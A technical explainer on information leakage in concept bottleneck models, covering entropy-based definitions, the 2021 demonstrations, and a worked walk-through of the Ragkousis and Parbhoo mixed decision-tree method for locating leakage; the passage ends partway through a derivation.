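# Finding and controlling information leakage in concept bottleneck models with decision trees

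## What concept bottleneck models are and how information leaks through them

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first predicts a set of concepts that people have named in advance, then predicts the final label only from those concepts. Given a photograph of a woodpecker, the model outputs values for concepts such as "red head", "black wings" and "solid breast pattern", then uses those values to predict the species. A person can read and correct the values. Researchers built such models for faces and animals as early as 2009. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave them their present name and showed that modern neural networks could take this form with little loss of accuracy.

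The appeal depends on the assumption that the value named "solid breast pattern" holds information only about the breast pattern. In many trained models, the concept values carry extra information about the label, and the second step of the model uses it. Researchers call this leakage.

### The two parts and how to train them

The first part of the model, the concept predictor g, maps an input x (here the pixels of a photograph) to a list of predicted concepts ĉ. The second part, the label predictor f, maps that list to a predicted label. Each training example consists of a photograph, its true concepts c, which annotators supply, and its true species y. Koh and colleagues used two such datasets. One has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The other has 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and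 narrowing of the joint space, and its label is a grade of arthritis severity.

A label predictor should be simple enough for a person to follow. To classify birds, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer, which adds up the concepts with fixed weights. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a decision tree. A tree sorts each example by a series of yes-or-no questions about its concepts until the example reaches a leaf, then predicts the most common label among the training examples in that leaf.

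The concept predictor outputs a probability for each concept, such as 0.83 for "solid breast pattern". The concept is soft if the label predictor receives the 0.83 itself, and hard if it receives the rounded value, 1.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In the table, the concept loss penalizes wrong concepts, the label loss penalizes wrong labels, and training minimizes their sum over all examples.

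| Training | Concept predictor g | Label predictor f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | minimises concept loss(g(x), c) | minimises label loss(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | minimises concept loss(g(x), c), then stays fixed | minimises label loss(f(g(x)), y) |
| Joint | g and f together minimise label loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ · concept loss(g(x), c) | (same objective) |

In independent training, the label predictor learns from the annotators' concepts and receives the concept predictor's outputs only at test time. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of an already trained concept predictor. Joint training trains both predictors together, and is the only one of the three methods in which label errors also affect the predicted concepts. The concept weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network without concepts,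 and as λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

On the birds, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test photographs, compared with 24.3% for the sequential model, 24.0% for the independent one and 17.5% for an ordinary network. The average concept error was nearly the same in all three concept models, between 3.1% and 3.4%. Koh and colleagues saw no trade-off here between accurate labels and accurate concepts. But better concept prediction does not seem to explain why the joint model predicted labels more accurately than the other two concept models.

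Unlike ordinary networks, these models let a user intervene at test time by replacing a predicted concept with its correct value. The label predictor then runs again on the corrected list. On the x-rays, supplying the true values of two of the ten concepts cut the root mean square error in the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

### Measuring information in bits

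Leakage can be defined using entropy, which measures, in bits, how uncertain a label is. The formula is H(y) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible labels and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely species give an entropy of 1 bit. If one species makes up 90% of the photographs and the other 10%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because guessing the more common species is usually right. Two hundred equally common species give 7.64 bits.

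Conditional entropy, H(y | c), is the average uncertainty about y that remains once c is known. Mutual information, I(y; c) = H(y) − H(y | c), is the average amount by which knowing c reduces the uncertainty about y. For example, if there are four equally common species and two of them have red heads, the species has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing whether the head is red leaves two candidates, so 1 bit remains, and the concept "red head" carries 1 bit of information about the species.

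A split in a decision tree works the same way. It is a question that divides the n examples at one point of the tree into two groups, of sizes n₁ and n₂. The information gain is the entropy of the label before the split minus the weighted average afterwards:

IG = H(y) − [ (n₁/n) · H(y in group 1) + (n₂/n) · H(y in group 2) ]

In an example from Ragkousis and Parbhoo, the true concepts available to the tree could not separate the red-bellied woodpecker from the red-headed woodpecker. The concept predictor's probability for "solid breast pattern" did separate them at a threshold of 70%, with most red-headed birds scoring above it and the red-bellied ones below. To illustrate the information gain with invented counts, suppose ten photographs of each species reach this split, so the entropy is 1 bit. Nine red-bellied birds and one red-headed bird fall below the threshold, and one red-bellied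 bird and nine red-headed birds fall above it. Each group has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits.

### A working definition of leakage

If every true concept has the same value for all twenty birds, those 0.53 bits cannot have come from the true concepts. They came from how confident the concept predictor was about each photograph. Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage accordingly, as the information about the label that the predicted concepts carry beyond the true ones:

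I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains when the true concepts are known. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the predicted concepts are known too. If the predicted concepts add no information, the two terms are equal and leakage is zero. Other researchers have proposed other measures, but this one suits a decision tree well because a tree can split on the true concepts until they no longer help, then try the predicted ones.

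How much can leak depends on what the named concepts leave out. A concept set c is complete when it holds all the information in the input x that matters for the label y, that is, when I(y; x | c) = 0. The model computes its predicted concepts ĉ from x, so ĉ cannot hold more information about the label than x does, and leakage, I(y; ĉ | c), cannot exceed I(y; x | c). *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) equates leakage about the label with I(y; x | c) > 0. This seems too strong, because that condition allows leakage but a given model may not leak.

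According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), concept sets are typically incomplete in practice because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need.

By the working definition, leakage is zero on the bird data when all 112 attributes are used, however the model is trained. Koh and colleagues cleaned the attributes by majority vote so that every bird of a species has the same values, and Ragkousis and Parbhoo note that the full set then distinguishes all the species. H(y | c), the ceiling on leakage, is therefore zero. A joint model could still store information about the species in its soft concepts, which would help when it got some of the named concepts wrong. The definition does not count this information as leakage because the true concepts already determine the species. To study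 leakage on birds, Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept 45 of the 112 attributes and treated the rest as missing.

### Why a probability holds more than a 0 or a 1

A hard concept has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit, while a probability written to two decimal places has 101 possible values and could carry up to 6.7 bits. Leakage depends on how much of this information remains once the true concept is known. A correct hard prediction adds nothing to the true concept, but a correct soft prediction can, because 0.55 and 0.98 both round to 1 and which of them a photograph gets may depend on the species shown.

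Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, explain where the variation comes from. A classifier draws a boundary through the space of possible inputs, with "solid breast pattern" on one side and its absence on the other. The probability it outputs depends on how far an input lies from that boundary, so it records the photograph's position along a direction that crosses the boundary. Much about a photograph besides the breast pattern can shift that position. With many soft concepts, the label predictor receives many such positions and can piece together a good part of the original input.

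Concept values can leak information and still be very accurate, because accuracy is computed after rounding, which discards the part that leaks. Joint training encourages leakage, since any information about the label in the concept values lowers the label loss. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on a small problem with two yes-or-no concepts and plotted the values that each model gave to the first concept. A hard model's values were close to 0 and 1, apart from the uncertain cases near 0.5. A jointly trained soft model with λ = 1 had essentially the same concept accuracy, but its values formed extra clusters that depended on the label and on the other concept. With λ = 0.01, the values followed the label more closely than the concept they were meant to represent.

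Hard concepts can also leak information. A hard prediction is sometimes wrong, and if errors are more common for one species than for another, they carry information about the label. An independently trained label predictor cannot learn that pattern, because it trains only on true concepts.

### The two demonstrations of 2021

The first public doubts came within a year of the paper by Koh and colleagues. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. The map for "wing pattern" marked the entire bird instead of just the wing. The maps for "leg color" missed the leg under each of the saliency methods they tried. This happened in both jointly and independently trained models. Two years later, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*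 (2023) reported similar maps and found that a model can output a value for a concept such as "bill shorter than head" when the relevant part of the bird is not visible.

These saliency maps are weak evidence of leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves warned that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. The maps could also look this way without leakage. In the cleaned bird data, every bird of a species has the same recorded leg colour, so a concept predictor can do well by recognising the whole bird without using the leg. The model would then have learned the wrong meaning for the concept, but the maps do not show how much of the extra information reaches the label.

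In a more telling experiment, Margeloiu and colleagues trained x-ray models with a single concept in the bottleneck, one for each of the ten concepts, and compared each with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the true value of the same concept. The oracle's root mean square error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, because one concept is rarely enough to determine the grade. The joint models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that a joint model reached with all ten concepts, so they were plainly getting information from something other than the concept itself. Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training. They judged that sequential and independent models performed roughly as well as the oracle, and suggested that independent training might be the only safe choice. But their sequential model also beat the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by between 0.02 and 0.09, which suggests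 that leakage may not be limited to joint training.

A month later, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and set the task of telling odd digits from even ones. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image. The true concepts therefore carried no information about the label, and a model that used only them should score 50%.

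The team first trained the concept predictor, without reference to odd and even. It was a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, and its outputs were converted to probabilities. They then kept that network fixed and trained a second one of the same design to predict odd or even from the two probabilities. It scored 69% on the test images.

The true concepts are constant here, so H(y | c) is the full 1 bit of the balanced label. A predictor that is right 69% of the time implies at least 0.11 bits of information about the label, all of which is leakage under the working definition. Mahinpei and colleagues traced this leakage to the main direction of variation among the images, a single number per image that alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "is a 4" output correlated with that number at −0.72, and the "is a 5" output at −0.67.

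Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts, since 4 and 5 are still digits and could be related to the task. They kept only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, with 500 training and 500 test images of each, and drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values. Each boundary defined a concept by which side of it an image fell on. They then predicted odd or even from these concepts, in hard and in soft form, and averaged the test accuracy over ten runs.

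| Random concepts | Hard | Soft | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A similar network using the pixels directly scored 99%. With enough soft concepts, even meaningless ones, most of the information in the image passes through the bottleneck. The hard column rises too, which Mahinpei and colleagues took as a warning that hard concepts can also encode more than intended. They are right that high accuracy doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. But information that the true concepts carry is not leakage in the sense of I(y; ĉ | c), so the last column is the better guide to leakage.

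A third experiment tested what happens when a concept is missing. Each example came from three independent random numbers, and the label was 1 if at least two of them were positive. The natural concepts are whether each number is positive, and together the three form a complete set. Without the third, the set is incomplete. The first two concepts agree half the time, which settles the label. When they disagree, the label depends entirely on the third, which is equally likely to be true or false. The uncertainty left in the label given the two concepts, H(y | c), is therefore 0.5 bits, and the best accuracy they allow is 75%. (The paper mistakenly gives about 83%.) A network that used the true values of the two concepts reached 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A jointly trained concept bottleneck model with the same two concepts reached an AUC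 of 0.999. Its two concept values also contained information about the missing third concept. Either value alone predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts are independent of one another in the data.

Even with all three concepts in the bottleneck, when there was no more information about the label to leak, the concepts still leaked into one another. Each concept's value predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, where 0.5 would mean no information. Leaving a spare, unlabelled slot in the bottleneck for the missing concept did not help either, because the slot did not reliably capture that concept from one training run to the next.

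Design choices unrelated to the concepts also change how much information leaks. On a toy problem with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, while the predicted concepts, passed on as raw numbers, reached 95.9%. Squashing those numbers into values between 0 and 1 lowered the accuracy to 89.5%, still well above that of the true concepts.

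*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) later found the same contrast on artificial data designed so that the concepts carry no information about the label. Accuracy was high with soft concepts and near 0.5, the level of guessing, with hard ones. Hard concepts with independent training became the standard remedy, but this approach reduces accuracy. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the reduction to the fact that the two parts cannot exchange information during training.

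### What leakage can damage

Leakage can make a model's explanations misleading. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease using the concept "increased tremors". If the predicted probability of tremors strongly predicts the disease, a doctor will naturally conclude that tremors and the disease go together in the data. With leakage, that conclusion does not follow, because the probability may be predictive due to something else in the recording. Parisini and colleagues raise a similar concern about tumours. A tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) correlates with its stage (how far the cancer has spread), so a value labelled "grade" may hold information about stage. The two have separate clinical definitions, and doctors need to assess each properly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*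 (2025) describes a stranger case, in which a model encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and so raised its score for the label "male".

Leakage can also cause a user's corrections to make predictions worse. Suppose that the concept predictor outputs 0.62 for "solid breast pattern" and that the label predictor has learned to treat values around 0.6 as a sign of the red-bellied woodpecker. A user who sees a solid breast and types in a 1 is correct, but the change removes that sign, so the prediction may get worse. Koh and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020, before anyone had written about leakage in these models. When they trained a joint x-ray model with a low concept weight (λ = 0.01), replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly raised the error. In a small two-concept problem, Parisini and colleagues found that the hard model's accuracy rose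 steadily as they corrected concepts, while leakier models did worse under correction. But some models leak and still improve when users correct them, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues from these that some leakage is worth having.

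## How to build the inspection tree

To decide how to handle leakage in a particular model, one needs to know which examples it affects and which concepts carry it. In an October 2024 preprint, Ragkousis and Parbhoo locate leakage by fitting a decision tree to the true concepts and then extending its leaves with soft concepts. They call the result a mixed concept bottleneck model because its label predictor receives both hard and soft concepts.

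### Why comparing two separate trees fails

A more obvious method, fitting one tree to hard concepts and another to soft concepts and then looking for leakage in the differences between them, goes wrong on a small invented dataset. Suppose 24 training photographs show three species, A, B and C, and annotators recorded three concepts for each.

| Red head | Solid breast | Long beak | Photographs |
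|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of C |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 of C |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of A, 5 of B |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of A, 5 of B |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of A |

A tree fitted to these true concepts splits first on "red head", which separates the eight photographs of C from the rest. It then splits the 16 photographs of red-headed birds on "solid breast", with 6 on one side and 10 on the other. A tree fitted to the soft concepts may use the same two concepts in the same order, but its thresholds can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If its best threshold for "solid breast" is 0.775, with 12 photographs below and 4 above, six birds with a solid breast fall on the "yes" side of the hard tree but the low side of the soft tree. The two trees then divide different groups of birds, so a difference between their later splits could come from leakage or from the different groups.

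Ragkousis and Parbhoo show the same problem on Morpho-MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits that comes with measurements of each digit's shape, such as its length and thickness. They cut each measurement into ranges and treated each range as a concept, for example "length: large". The structures of the hard tree and the soft tree were too different to match up. They note that even if both trees start with the same concept, different thresholds can produce completely different groups.

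The method keeps the hard tree unchanged and allows soft concepts only inside its leaves. Each soft split therefore divides a group whose members share the same true values for the concepts on their path.

### Training the concept predictor and the global tree

The first step is to train the concept predictor on the true concepts, without the labels. Every later step uses this network without retraining it. For the bird images, Ragkousis and Parbhoo used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, but any network that outputs a probability for each concept would work.

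The second step is to fit the global tree to the true concepts and the labels, with a minimum leaf size. For the invented dataset, we use a minimum of four photographs. At the root, "red head" has an information gain of 0.92 bits, compared with 0.40 for "solid breast" and 0.25 for "long beak", so the tree splits on "red head". Among the red-headed birds, splitting on "solid breast" gains another 0.09 bits. The tree can't split them on "long beak", because only two of them have a long beak and that leaf would be too small.

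The third step is to list the decision paths, one for each leaf, and to note which concepts each path uses.

| Leaf | Path | Photographs | Concepts on the path | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red head = 0 | 8 of C | red head | solid breast, long beak |
| 2 | red head = 1, solid breast = 0 | 1 of A, 5 of B | red head, solid breast | long beak |
| 3 | red head = 1, solid breast = 1 | 5 of A, 5 of B | red head, solid breast | long beak |

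Leaf 1 holds a single species, so there is nothing left to learn there. The other two leaves still mix A and B, and leakage could help separate them.

The minimum leaf size is the smallest number of examples that a path can describe. Ragkousis and Parbhoo used 150 for the digits, 1 for the birds, and 30 for a third dataset, MIMIC-IV, which contains records of intensive-care patients. The label in MIMIC-IV is whether the patient survived, and the concepts grade the condition of six organ systems. On the digits, the tree had 147 nodes, including those in sub-trees, with a minimum of 150. It had 795 with a minimum of 20 and 2,455 with a minimum of 5.

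### Calibrating the probabilities

A concept predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives "solid breast" a probability of 0.8 in each of a set of photographs, about 80% of those photographs should show a solid breast. Deep networks tend to be overconfident, so predictions with a probability of 0.94 may be correct only 80% of the time. The fourth step corrects this by rescaling the outputs.

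Before a network outputs a probability, it computes a number z, called a logit, which can take any value. For a yes-or-no concept, the probability is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Platt scaling replaces this with

p = σ(a·z + b)

and chooses the numbers a and b so that the resulting probabilities fit the annotations as well as possible. The usual practice is to choose them on photographs that the network did not train on, because a network is often more confident about examples it has already met. Ragkousis and Parbhoo do not say which photographs they used for this step.

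Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0 for "solid breast" in the invented dataset. A raw probability of 0.941 corresponds to a logit of 2.77. Half of that is 1.39, which gives a calibrated probability of 0.80.

Temperature scaling does the same job for mutually exclusive concepts, such as the ranges "small", "medium" and "large". Here the probabilities must add up to 1, and they depend on all the logits in the group. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T:

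p_k = e^(z_k / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

A T greater than 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which makes the network less confident but doesn't change which concept in the group is most probable. Ragkousis and Parbhoo used Platt scaling for the birds and temperature scaling for the digits and the patients.

They call calibration crucial to the tree's interpretability, because a person can make sense of a rule such as "the predictor is less than 70% confident that the breast is solid" only if predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Calibration matters much less for finding leakage. Platt scaling with a positive a never changes the order of the photographs, so a threshold can separate the same sets of photographs before and after scaling. CART, the standard tree algorithm, will therefore split the training photographs in the same way, with the same information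 gain, and only the printed threshold changes. Temperature scaling can change the order when a group has three or more concepts, because each probability also depends on the other logits, so it can change the splits too.

Calibration does not remove leakage either. It guarantees that the probabilities are right on average, but photographs of species A may still tend to get 0.9 while photographs of species B get 0.7.

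### Extending the leaves

The fifth step prepares a new list of concept values for the photographs in each leaf. The concepts on the path to that leaf become soft, so each photograph receives the calibrated probability. All other concepts stay hard and keep their true values. In leaf 3, "red head" and "solid breast" become soft and "long beak" stays hard. The ten photographs, in order of their probability for "solid breast", then look like this (the raw probabilities are there only for comparison):

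| Species | Solid breast, raw | Solid breast, calibrated | Red head, calibrated | Long beak, true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0 |
| A | 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1 |
| A | 0.970 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0 |
| A | 0.941 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 0.900 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0 |
| B | 0.845 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0 |
| B | 0.775 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0 |
| A | 0.692 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1 |
| B | 0.599 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0 |
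| B | 0.308 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0 |

A training photograph's true concepts determine its leaf, so the last photograph belongs in leaf 3 even though the predictor gives its breast only a 0.40 chance of being solid.

Only the concepts on the path are softened because their true values are the same in all ten photographs, which show a red head and a solid breast. Any information about the species in those two probabilities must therefore go beyond the true values.

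"Long beak" is different because its true value still varies within the leaf. Both long-beaked birds are species A, but the minimum leaf size prevents the tree from using this real information. If "long beak" were soft, the sub-tree could lower its threshold until two more photographs joined the long-beaked pair. The group of four would meet the minimum size, and the resulting gain would come partly from true beak length. Keeping the concept hard prevents this. A hard concept can still appear lower in a sub-tree if it becomes useful only after a soft split.

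The sixth step is to fit a new tree to these values in each leaf, with the same minimum leaf size as before, so ten photographs can divide only into groups of 4 and 6, 5 and 5, or 6 and 4. For "solid breast", the best division comes from the threshold 0.775, halfway between 0.75 and 0.80. Four photographs of A fall above it, and five of B and one of A fall below. The information gain of 0.61 bits is the estimate of leakage for this leaf. No threshold on "red head" gains more than 0.03 bits. Neither new group is large enough to split again, so the sub-tree stops there. On the raw probabilities, the threshold would have been 0.92, with the same photographs on each side.

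This reading would not hold if the sub-tree had a smaller minimum leaf size. If the sub-tree could make leaves of two photographs, it could split off the two long-beaked birds using their true values, and that split would come from the looser limit rather than from leakage.

Leaf 2 gets no sub-tree because its six photographs are too few to make two groups of four. Leaf 1 does not need one.

### Merging the trees and classifying new photographs

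The seventh step is to replace each extended leaf with its sub-tree. The invented example gives this mixed model:

```
red head?
  no  -> C
  yes -> solid breast?
           no  -> B
           yes -> probability of solid breast above 0.775?   (soft)
                    no  -> B
                    yes -> A
```

Merging is optional. Ragkousis and Parbhoo recommend it when the tree is small enough to read as a whole, but acknowledge that very large datasets make this difficult. Their full tree for the digits, even with a minimum leaf size of 150, took four images to print. When a tree is this large, a user can examine one decision path at a time.

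The global tree assigns a new photograph to a leaf, and that leaf's sub-tree, if it has one, gives the label. Suppose the calibrated probabilities are 0.91 for "red head", 0.62 for "solid breast" and 0.20 for "long beak". These round to 1, 1 and 0, so the photograph goes to leaf 3. The global tree alone cannot separate A from B at that leaf. The sub-tree compares 0.62 with 0.775 and predicts B.

The paper can be read in two ways, and rounding the predictions like this follows one of them. A diagram shows classification as a conversation in which a human annotator supplies the hard concepts, and the concept predictor supplies probabilities only if the annotator's answers are not enough. By contrast, the pseudocode passes predicted concepts to both the global tree and the sub-trees, and the formal problem description includes no test-set annotations.

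The published results fit the pseudocode better. On all three datasets, the hard model with a decision tree has exactly the same test accuracy as an independently trained model whose tree receives the predicted probabilities (46.51% on the birds, for example). Identical scores are expected if both trees used predictions, because a tree fitted to zeros and ones splits at 0.5, so a probability of 0.83 takes the same branch as a 1. If the hard model had used annotations, the scores would almost certainly differ, because the predictor gets about 5% of the bird concepts wrong. The comparison covers only the global tree, but the pseudocode gives the sub-trees the same predicted values. The hard concepts at test time are therefore most likely rounded predictions. Anyone reproducing the published figures should confirm this in the paper's public code.

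Choosing between rounded predictions and annotations can change the tree's prediction. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.48 for "red head" and 0.85 for "solid breast" on a red-headed bird of species A. Rounding 0.48 to 0 sends the bird to leaf 1, where the label is C. The annotation sends it to leaf 3, where 0.85 is above the threshold and the label is A. Annotations are better for measuring leakage on new photographs, because the working definition compares the predicted concepts with the true ones. To find out how accurate the model will be in use, where nobody supplies annotations, rounded predictions are the right test.

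A few other details need settling in any implementation:

- The thresholds in the sub-trees refer to calibrated probabilities, so new photographs need the same calibration. The published pseudocode leaves this out of the test procedure.
- For mutually exclusive concepts, rounding at 0.5 can fail. If "small", "medium" and "large" have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, all three round to 0. Elsewhere in the paper, Ragkousis and Parbhoo set the most probable concept in such a group to 1 and the others to 0.
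- If a user corrects "solid breast" to 1, the correction should decide the leaf but should not replace the probability inside the sub-tree. Otherwise the 1 would count as a probability above 0.775, and the model would predict A for every bird corrected in this way.

### Pseudocode and cost

Ragkousis and Parbhoo call this short procedure MCBM-Seq because its concept predictor stays fixed, as in sequential training, while the sub-trees learn from its outputs.

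```
TRAIN (inputs x, true concepts c, labels y, minimum leaf size m)
  g    = concept predictor trained on (x, c)
  s    = calibration fitted to the outputs of g
  tree = decision tree fitted to (c, y) with minimum leaf size m
  for each leaf L of tree:
      D = training examples whose true concepts lead to L
      K = concepts on the path to L
      for each example in D:
          v[k] = calibrated probability of k   if k is in K
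          v[k] = true value of k               otherwise
      subtree[L] = decision tree fitted to (v, y) on D,
                   with minimum leaf size m

PREDICT (new input x)
  p = s(g(x))
  h = p converted to 0s and 1s
  L = leaf of tree that h leads to
  return the label from subtree[L], using p for concepts in K
         and h for the others
```

The extra cost over an ordinary model with a decision tree is small. The expensive part is training the concept predictor, which happens once. Fitting a decision tree to n examples with k concepts takes on the order of k · n · log₂ n operations. Each training example belongs to exactly one leaf, so the leaf sizes n₁, n₂, … add up to n, and the sub-trees together cost

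k · (n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂ + …) ≤ k · n · log₂ n

Building all the sub-trees therefore takes no more work than building a second tree on the full dataset. In the invented example, the global tree takes about 3 × 24 × 4.58 = 330 units of work. The sub-trees, with 8, 6 and 10 photographs, together take about 218.

### Choosing between CART and CHAID

The procedure works with different tree-growing algorithms. Ragkousis and Parbhoo used CART for the bird data and CHAID for the digit and patient data, but did not explain why.

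CART (classification and regression trees) tries every concept and every threshold and chooses the split that most reduces the mixture of labels, measured by entropy or a similar quantity, Gini impurity. It then repeats the search in each of the two groups. CART does not test whether a split could be due to chance, and it accepts even a tiny gain unless the user sets a limit.

CHAID (chi-squared automatic interaction detection) accepts a split only if it is statistically significant. It works with categories, so probabilities must first go into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8. For each concept, CHAID merges the categories whose labels do not differ significantly. A chi-squared test then calculates how likely differences at least as large as the remaining ones would be if the concept and the label were unrelated. CHAID corrects each result for the number of ways it could have merged the categories,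 then splits on the concept with the most significant result. If no concept is significant at the chosen level, often 5%, the branch ends. A split can create more than two groups.

There is a direct link between information gain and significance. If a concept has no relation to the label, then for a split of n examples with a gain of IG bits, the quantity

G = 2 · ln 2 · n · IG

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. A machine-learning library relies on this relation to accept or reject splits, as described in hugiml-core's *Source code for hugiml.rpte_bounded_lookahead_leafwise*. It also makes the significance threshold stricter according to the number of candidate splits, because the best of many useless candidates can look good by luck.

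For the split in leaf 3, n is 10 and the gain is 0.61 bits, so G is 8.5. With two groups and two species, the chi-squared distribution gives a probability of about 0.4% for a value this high. Multiplying by the number of candidate splits, which is six (three divisions for each of two soft concepts), gives about 2%, so the split would pass a 5% test.

But the approximation is poor for so few photographs. If we pick four photographs at random from five of A and five of B, the exact chance that all four show the same species is 10 in 210, or 4.8%. Multiplying this by six gives 29%, so the split may well be due to chance. A significance test is therefore most reliable in large leaves, such as those with at least 150 digits, and offers little protection against chance splits in leaves with only a few photographs.

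CHAID seems safer when leaves are large and the aim is to decide whether leakage is present. CART can place a threshold between any two photographs, which makes it better at finding the exact probability that separates two species, but its splits need checking on other data. The global tree and the sub-trees must use the same algorithm with the same settings. Otherwise, a sub-tree could grow simply because its rules were less strict.

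### The version for jointly trained models

Ragkousis and Parbhoo adapted the procedure for jointly trained models, whose concepts tend to leak more, and named the variant MCBM-Joint.

A standard decision tree cannot take part in joint training directly. Joint training adjusts the concept predictor in small steps according to how the label loss would change, and a small change in a probability usually leaves the tree's output unchanged. A single linear layer therefore served as a temporary label predictor. Joint training started from the already trained concept predictor and ran for another 50 passes through the data for the digits and the patients, and 100 for the birds. The tree then replaced the linear layer.

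The global tree stays the same because it depends only on the true concepts and the labels. Only the sub-trees change, because they use the probabilities from the jointly trained predictor. Suppose joint training has raised the "solid breast" probability above 0.93 for all five photographs of species A in leaf 3 and left it below 0.75 for all five of species B. A single split then separates the two species completely, with an information gain of 1 bit instead of 0.61.

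Ragkousis and Parbhoo do not calibrate these probabilities because they argue that the values no longer express the predictor's confidence that a concept is present. A value of 0.95 may mean that the breast looks solid, or that the bird looks like species A and a high value lowers the label loss. Platt scaling could make the values match the annotations on average, and it would not change which photographs a CART split could separate. But readers would be more likely to think the threshold describes the breast, which it may not.

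The paper presents joint sub-trees as another option for birds that neither the true concepts nor the ordinary sub-trees can identify. A user can accept the majority label from the global tree, use a sub-tree whose thresholds have a fairly natural meaning, or use a joint sub-tree that is usually more accurate but harder to interpret.

MCBM-Joint replaces the linear layer with a tree, so it shows what a tree can extract from the jointly trained concepts. The linear layer may have used the same probabilities differently. Inspecting a joint model already in use would also require checking how closely the mixed model's predictions match the original's.

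## How to read leakage from the tree

In the invented bird example, a split on the probability of "solid breast" gained 0.61 bits, and that gain served as the estimate of leakage in its leaf. Ragkousis and Parbhoo justify using the gain this way with a short derivation, which also shows why gains from different leaves can't simply be added.

### Why the information gain estimates leakage

Take one leaf of the global tree. Let c_s stand for the true concepts on the path to that leaf, and ĉ_k for the soft concept that the sub-tree splits on first. The leakage through that soft concept is

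I(y; ĉ_k | c_s) = H(y | c_s) − H(y | ĉ_k, c_s)

This is the working definition of leakage, narrowed to one predicted concept and to the true concepts on one path.

A tree contains only counts of examples, so Ragkousis and Parbhoo approximate both terms from those counts. If the leaf holds n examples and the soft split divides them into groups of n₁ and n₂, the two approximations are

H(y | c_s) ≈ H(y in the leaf)

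H(y | ĉ_k, c_s) ≈ (n₁/n) · H(y in group 1) + (n₂/n) · H(y in group 2)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the information gain of the split, so the gain approximates I(y; ĉ_k | c_s).

The first approximation is to use the entropy in one leaf in place of H(y | c_s), which averages over every combination of values that the path concepts can take, such as a red head with a solid breast or a red head without one. The leaf covers only the combination that leads to it, so the gain estimates leakage only for the examples in that leaf.

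The second approximation is that a split records only whether a soft concept's probability lies above a threshold, although the probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose species A tends to get probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8, while species B gets values on both sides of that range. The probability then carries a lot of information about the species, but a single split at 0.7 captures only part of it. A second split at 0.8 can recover more.

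Both entropies also come from a limited number of training examples, so a chance pattern can look like leakage.

The derivation works only because the path concepts have the same true values throughout the leaf. In an ordinary tree fitted to soft concepts, a split on "solid breast" near the root would also gain information, but much of that information would come from whether the breast really is solid.

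A sub-tree can contain several soft splits. If the second one uses another concept, ĉ_j, the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(y; ĉ_k, ĉ_j | c_s) = I(y; ĉ_k | c_s) + I(y; ĉ_j | ĉ_k, c_s)

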